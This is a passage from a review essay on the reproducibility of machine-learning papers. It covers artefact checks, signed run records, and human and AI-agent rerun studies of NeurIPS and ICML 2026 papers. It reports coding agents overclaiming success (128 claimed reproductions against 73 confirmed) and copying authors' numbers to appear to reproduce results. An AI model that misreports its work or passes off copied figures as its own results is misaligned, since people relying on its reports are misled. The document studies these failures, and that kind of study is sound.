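Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that ruling out forgery would require all the code and data, and reviewers with the time and computers to rerun everything. Their scheme would still make fraud a little harder. It would also leave evidence, because authors caught with a forged results file could hardly blame carelessness. Honest authors might find their own mistakes while preparing the files. The check is worth adopting because it takes little effort and catches real errors, but the labels should not make readers more confident that an experiment took place.

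Keita and Homan designed K-Veritas to provide stronger evidence. A separate program monitors the experiment and records hashes of the code, settings and printed output, along with the reported scores and processor activity. An independent service signs the record, and anyone can verify the signature. The service also counts runs that failed or that researchers discarded, which makes it harder to report only the best run.

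The signature proves that nobody has altered the record, but the experiment could still be a sham. Keita and Homan acknowledge that authors could write a program that keeps the processors busy and prints whatever numbers they like, or could do the unfavourable runs outside the system. The signed record would also be less useful for hosted models, because most of the computing happens on the provider's machines. A record of the prompts the provider received and the outputs it returned, signed by the provider, would be better evidence but would require the provider's cooperation.

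### Before or after acceptance

Hicsonmez and colleagues want artefacts checked before acceptance because little happens to a faulty paper afterwards. They particularly worry that papers with impressive but irreproducible scores can keep honest work out of conferences by making it look worse in comparison. Treude and colleagues add that AI has made polished writing easy to produce, so reviewers should spend less time on the prose and more on the evidence. They warn that AI can also make a weak artefact look polished, and that reviewers will need to give up other work to make time for these checks.

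Checking artefacts after acceptance saves the committee from spending weeks on papers that the conference then rejects. It also lets evaluators use the authors' machines and get faults repaired, since the authors no longer need to be anonymous. The drawback is that authors can ignore the process or fail it without consequence. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences. Only 40% came with artefacts, of which 44% ran, and the introduction of artefact committees brought no statistically significant improvement. The committees may still have had an effect that was too small or too variable to detect.

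USENIX Security split its artefact decisions for 2026 into two stages. It scheduled the decision on whether artefacts were available for 9 June, two days before final papers were due, and the decision on the other badges for 29 July. SPIN, a conference on software verification, requires artefacts for full tool papers but not for other papers, according to its *Artifact Evaluation*. D'Elia and colleagues suggest that paper reviewers write down which results they expect an artefact to support, so that authors no longer decide this alone.

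It would make sense to check an evaluation paper's artefacts partly before acceptance and partly after. Reviewers can open the links and recompute the scores before acceptance, because the outputs already exist and the checks are cheap. For a new benchmark, someone should also run the harness on a few items at this stage, since other researchers will depend on it. A paid rerun of the evaluation can wait until after acceptance, but it should follow quickly, while the provider still offers the model.

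## What independent teams and AI agents find when they rerun papers

Artefact committees see only what authors choose to submit. Other researchers have picked published papers themselves and tried to reproduce their results, which gives better evidence about which artefacts make a difference. This work used to take skilled people months. In 2026 AI agents began doing it for thousands of papers, quickly but with many mistakes.

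### Reruns by people

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) is the best-known early count. Edward Raff tried to replicate the results of 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%). Because he wrote his own code, this figure measures replicability. It suggests that a paper's written description is often enough for an expert to replicate its results, but that more than a third of the time it isn't.

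*Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* reports that in the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an annual event in which researchers retest published papers, experts failed to reproduce more than a third of the papers even with code and data. The similarity between these two failure rates doesn't show that code makes no difference, because the papers and the standards for success were different.

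In *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022) reran eight papers from EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They concluded that the released code needed much improvement, and recommended self-contained releases with an explicit script for each result.

The most useful study by a human team compares papers that shared different artefacts. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) started with 30 highly cited AI studies and dropped eight that needed data or hardware the team could not get. The team fully reproduced six of the remaining 22 and partly reproduced five. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers that shared both code and data. With only 11 successes in total, that must be six papers out of seven, which leaves five successes among the other 15. The gap is large, but the groups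 are so small that a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time even if sharing code made no difference (Fisher's exact test).

They also found that if the code was available, the quality of its documentation did not matter. Seven papers are too few to establish this, and a team determined to finish a study will put up with bad instructions longer than an ordinary reader would. Still, the finding is a good reason for authors to publish untidy code rather than wait until they have time to tidy it.

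### What code and weights are worth to an agent

Several benchmarks measure how well agents rerun or replicate papers. CORE-Bench (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent the code and data from 90 papers whose results are known to be reproducible. Recent models have effectively saturated it, so rerunning working code is no longer much of an obstacle. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets a much harder task, replicating 20 ICML papers from scratch, and divides the work into 8,316 parts that a grader can mark separately.

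Neither benchmark can measure the effect of authors leaving something out, because the designers chose what the agent would get. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave agents whatever had been released with 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, usually from the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the central claim, and set a tolerance and a limit on computing time. The agent had to produce the number from an experiment it ran itself. A separate language model then graded the run from its logs and outputs, and treated the agent's report as unverified.

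The agent that did best overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got these results. The last column is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts.

| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced | Rate | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 | 41% | 26–58% |
| Code and data, no weights | 33 | 9 | 27% | 15–44% |
| No code (public data) | 33 | 4 | 12% | 5–27% |

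Another agent, Muse Spark 1.2, reached 15% on the papers without code, the best rate for that group. The difference between the first and last rows is statistically clear, but the difference between the first two is not. The other three agents also did about as well without weights as with them, with success rates differing by at most nine percentage points. Across all four agents, 60 of 268 attempts (22%) succeeded when the authors had released code, and 13 of 132 (10%) succeeded when they had not. Code therefore seems to matter more than weights, at least for experiments that need little enough compute for an agent to retrain the model.

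Nobody assigned authors at random to release or withhold code, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Authors who keep their code private may also write vaguer papers. The low rates are weak evidence of how many of the papers are sound. Each agent tried each paper only once, and Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost. Stronger agents would probably have reproduced more.

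The agents also gave up early, with failed attempts using an average of 29% of their computing budget. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to code the method from the paper's description without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Having the authors' own main script to run helped but did not guarantee success. Of the 73 successful attempts, 58 ran it, compared with 160 of the 299 failed attempts for which there was a record.

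Agents also often misjudged whether they had succeeded. They claimed 128 reproductions, while the automatic grader found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the grader found 10, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the grader found 27. Three people who marked the runs without seeing the automatic grades agreed with the grader fairly well (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Without the logs, an agent's report that it reproduced a paper, or failed to, is very weak evidence.

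### Agents that inspect the code

Having an agent compare a paper with its code takes far fewer resources than repeating the experiments. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues did this for 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the main track. Their tool, AuditOwl, retrieved code for 87. It linked every result it tried to trace to the code that produced it in only 8% of papers.

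That 87% is much higher than the share of NeurIPS papers that Hicsonmez and colleagues found to have code, probably in part because the 87% comes from a sample of only empirical papers. Salunkhe and colleagues, who also looked for code in the supplementary files, found it for 77% of the 687 papers they classified.

AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. Most concerned incomplete code or differences between the paper's description and the code. Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect, or 10% counting trivial ones. The findings are therefore mostly real, but the check does not show how many faults the tool missed or how often it failed to find code that was there, so the 8% could be too low.

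Other evidence suggests that agents miss many discrepancies between papers and code. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* mentions a test with 92 real discrepancies, of which the best system found 46.7%.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, measured what agents miss without paying experts to write an answer key. When people cannot get a paper's code to work, they often report the problem on its GitHub page. The team collected 7,553 such reports about 1,149 papers, hid them from the agents, and asked the agents to predict up to ten problems by reading the paper and the code, without running anything.

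On ICLR 2026 papers, the best agent (OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5) predicted something related to at least one reported problem for 89.7% of the papers and identified at least one problem exactly for 59.7%. Across all individual reports, it identified only 25.4% exactly. Each attempt cost $1.26 on average. The agents were better at spotting missing files and wrong settings than crashes late in a run or wrong numbers that raise no error, since finding these last two usually requires running the code.

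Li and colleagues also report a false positive rate of at most 3.5%, but this only measures how often an agent still reported a problem after the authors had fixed it in the code. An agent could do well on this and still raise many other complaints that nobody needs to act on. For 89 papers where the agent's top prediction did not match the one problem that people had reported, Li and colleagues inspected that prediction and found concrete evidence for all 89 predictions.

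### Two large reruns of ICML 2026

The largest attempt so far was a competition in which Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and the research site alphaXiv invited people to use their coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. It ran from 15 July to 2 August, with $4,000 of computing credit as the main prizes, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Contestants published a logbook for each paper, with a page for each major claim and the commands, results and files behind it. In their guide, the organisers instructed agents to attempt a reproduction even if a paper had no code.

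Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It judged 266 papers (12%) fully reproduced. Some of the problems were real, including a flawed theorem, and authors had begun to make corrections.

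Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. If these are all among the 23% of papers (about 512) with an apparent fault, then teams disagreed about nearly half of that group. A commenter replying to ProCreations, the contestant provisionally in second place, used the public records to show how such conflicts arise. One theoretical result was supposed to hold for values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested exactly 2/3, at 60 network sizes, and the result failed. Another contestant's agent tested lower values at three sizes, attributed a miss near the boundary to slow convergence, and reported success. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own conclusion, and the commenter pointed out that the verdict therefore applies to the logbook rather than the paper.

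The scoring may have encouraged shallow work. Hugging Face gave two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, and one point for a small-scale reproduction. Giving equal points for falsification was sensible because it removed any reason to favour confirming a paper's claims. But a contestant could score more by covering hundreds of papers than by investigating one carefully. ProCreations submitted 352 counted logbooks in 19 days.

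SAI, co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, reviewed a smaller and more select sample: all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press report, says SAI completed 105 reruns, although it also says only 104 of the papers had open code. SAI reproduced more than 40% of a paper's claims in 34 cases and more than 80% in only eight.

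These figures look much worse than they are. The median paper had 28–30% of its claims reproduced, but this rose to 42–50% when SAI excluded experiments that never ran, stopped early or exceeded its hardware. SAI also set a stricter standard than RECLAIM, where an agent had to reproduce only one result, usually the one that needed the fewest resources. A paper could therefore pass RECLAIM's test and fail SAI's on the same facts. The 8% here, RECLAIM's 41% and the competition's 12% can't be meaningfully compared without the definition of success behind each.

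### False claims, missing files and weak agents

A failed rerun is a reason to stop believing a paper's result only if it failed because the claim is false. A rerun can also fail because the paper left out something necessary, or because the person or agent doing it was not skilled enough.

| Cause | What it may look like | How to test for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claim | The authors' code runs as intended and gives a different answer | Check the units, metric and settings, then have another team repeat it |
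| Missing artefact | Nothing in the release could produce the number | Search the supplementary files, then ask the authors |
| Weak agent | It stops early, changes the experiment or cannot install the software | Have a stronger agent or a person try, starting with an easier result from the same paper |

SAI's review contains clear examples of the first two. The main advantage one paper claimed for its method was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. Another paper presented a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but the release included neither the judge nor a script for calculating the table, so nobody outside the team can check whether the scores are correct.

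A weak rerun can make a sound claim look false. The organisers of the ICML competition withdrew one alleged falsification after finding that the rerun had compared running times in different units. In RECLAIM, 76 attempts followed the right procedure but still missed the published number by more than the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot say how many of these misses come from the agents, from ordinary variation or from errors in the papers, because no person reran the same experiments on the same machines.

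An agent can also appear to succeed by copying a result. In nine RECLAIM attempts, the agent's main failing was that it repeated a number the authors had supplied with the code. The grader gave no credit for this, but a less careful grader might have.

The best attempt to separate the causes comes from STAI-X, whose checklist has a row for each figure or table. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, describe how an agent checked 133 results in its 36 accepted papers before publication. For each result i, the agent recorded

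Sᵢ = (Eᵢ, Fᵢ, Mᵢ)

where E is whether the code produced any output, F lists whatever limited or spoiled the check, and M is whether the output matched the paper. A second agent then decided whether the authors needed to do anything,

Aᵢ = q(Sᵢ, Dᵢ, B, P)

taking into account what the authors had declared about that result (D), the time and equipment available (B), and the conference's rules (P). The letters only label the inputs to a judgement, and there is no formula to calculate. But keeping S and A apart prevents the agent from treating every failed run as the authors' fault.

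The code failed to produce output for 85 of the 133 results, often because of a 30-minute limit on each check. The agent judged that 68 of these failures required nothing from the authors. It also recommended a clarification or repair for three of the 48 results where the code did run. After people reviewed the agent's proposals, the conference raised 20 issues about ten papers with their authors. All were eventually closed, some without anyone having verified a full reproduction.

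Dong and colleagues give an invented example in which a paper's results are correct but don't match its code's output. The paper reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, while the code prints the squares of those numbers, 0.64 and 0.36, because the script omits a square root. A rerun alone could not have shown that the mistake was in the code rather than the paper.

They also repeated the audit of those ten papers with blank checklists. The agent then asked for action on 72% of results, compared with 58% when it could read the authors' answers. The answers influenced the agent, but they may not have made it more accurate, since there was no independent record of which requests were justified. An author could presumably use the checklist to excuse a real fault. An agent that can inspect the code should be harder to fool than the NeurIPS checklist assistant was, but they did not test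 this.

### How far this applies to evaluation papers

Most of these studies cover papers that train models, so their rates do not apply directly to papers that evaluate models. RECLAIM left out papers that need a paid service. This rule excluded 15 papers in the pool Salunkhe and colleagues drew from, and it would exclude most evaluations of commercial models. AuditOwl's sample came from the main NeurIPS track, not the track for evaluations and datasets.

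The finding about code probably carries over to evaluation research, because an agent that has to rebuild a harness from a written description can easily get the prompt or the grading rule wrong. The finding about weights has no simple equivalent, because evaluators often test models that belong to someone else. SAI found four papers that relied on models that are no longer available.

*ReproRepo* is the only one of these studies that reports benchmark papers separately. People had reported reproduction problems for 107 of the 460 papers in the 2024 NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track (23%), compared with 410 of 4,037 in the main track (10%). The higher rate may arise because other researchers download benchmarks to use them, and so have more chances to run into problems, rather than because benchmarks are worse. The agents were also worse at predicting the problems with benchmark papers.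 The best one exactly identified 12.2% of the reports about benchmark papers and 23.9% of those about main-track papers. Benchmark authors should therefore rely less on an automatic check of their code and more on having somebody use it.

The ICML competition let contestants replace a commercial model with a similar open one and still earn full credit, if the model was not itself the paper's contribution. This makes sense for a paper about a new way of organising agents, but it creates another difficulty for evaluations, where the claim is often about a particular model. If a paper reports that commercial model A scored 62% on a legal test, and a contestant gets 55% with an open model, the new score is useful information about the test but not evidence against the 62%.

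Some of the competition's reruns of benchmark papers were also very limited. SPEED-Bench tests methods for making language models generate text faster. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, ran a small commercial model on five problems from an unrelated mathematics test, reported 60% accuracy, and estimated that this earned five points for small-scale reproduction. That result provides no evidence about SPEED-Bench, though the logbook does label the work as small-scale and shows what was done.

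With evaluation papers, an agent can also recalculate a score from saved outputs, an advantage that none of these studies measured. In RECLAIM, itself an evaluation paper, Salunkhe and colleagues explain that rerunning their agents would not give the same transcripts. They released their logs and outputs so that others can repeat the grading. Item-level outputs probably matter more to evaluation papers than any other artefact, but no large rerun study has tested this yet.

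### What cheap reruns change for authors

A RECLAIM attempt cost $12.21 on average, and the static checks in *ReproRepo* cost about a tenth of that. Full reruns are still expensive. SAI estimated a median cost of about $8,900 for an ICML oral paper at Google's public cloud prices, with 17 papers above $100,000 and one close to $2.2 million. Evaluations often cost far less to rerun, especially when the test has a few hundred questions. Researchers who publish an evaluation like this should now expect strangers to run their code within weeks, and some to do so carelessly.

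Authors can run the same check before submitting by giving an agent the paper and a clean copy of the release, without their own notes, and asking it to reproduce each main claim. In the STAI-X repeat audits, this took a median of 40 minutes per paper. If the agent cannot find the grader prompt, other people probably won't either. Authors should read the log as well as the verdict, because an agent may report success after copying a number from the paper. Dong and colleagues cite a study in which agents did this when files were missing.

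The RECLAIM failures suggest that authors should publish some intermediate numbers, so that anyone rebuilding part of the method can check it before going further. For an evaluation, authors could publish the exact prompts, replies and marks for 20 questions, along with the score on those questions alone. A team whose grader marks the saved replies differently would then find its mistake before paying to run the model. Authors should also label any command that only reprints saved results.

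When someone reports a failure, the authors need enough information to tell which of the three causes produced it. They can reasonably ask the person who did the rerun to share the log and to contact them before announcing that a claim is false. These exchanges can be quick. In one at STAI-X, a reviewer asked which settings and label files belonged to a demonstration, the author answered within six hours, and the reviewer closed the issue within 15 hours of asking.

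Cheap reruns give authors a reason to withhold their code, since publishing it exposes any discrepancies in it and an agent can find little in a paper without code. SAI could rerun only papers that came with something to run, so papers without code could not appear among its failures. Anyone who publishes such a review should list the papers without code beside the others and count their claims as unverified.

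### Publishing a rerun

Researchers who rerun a paper carefully have had few places to publish the result. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) argues that flawed papers waste the time of people who build on them and draw attention away from more rigorous work. NeurIPS has now made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of its 2026 conference, as an experiment.

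The reproducibility track at NeurIPS accepts studies that either confirm or fail to reproduce results from papers published at leading venues since 2025. Under the *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) must first review and accept each study. The NeurIPS organisers then check only that it suits the track. The studies count as TMLR publications and do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

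NeurIPS suggests this track for work that replicates and stress-tests benchmarks, and the Evaluations & Datasets Track for work with broader lessons about evaluation. Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists the first year's 16 accepted papers, which their authors will present in Sydney on 10 December. They include a study of how reliable web agents are on existing benchmarks. AuditOwl won the award for best paper.

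Two of the original papers each drew two reproduction studies, so readers will be able to compare independent attempts. But 16 papers is very few compared with the 2,226 that agents examined in 19 days. The track is valuable because reviewers have read each study, which nobody has done for most of the competition's logbooks. Agents could sensibly search widely for possible faults, while people investigate the serious ones and publish their findings in a track like this.
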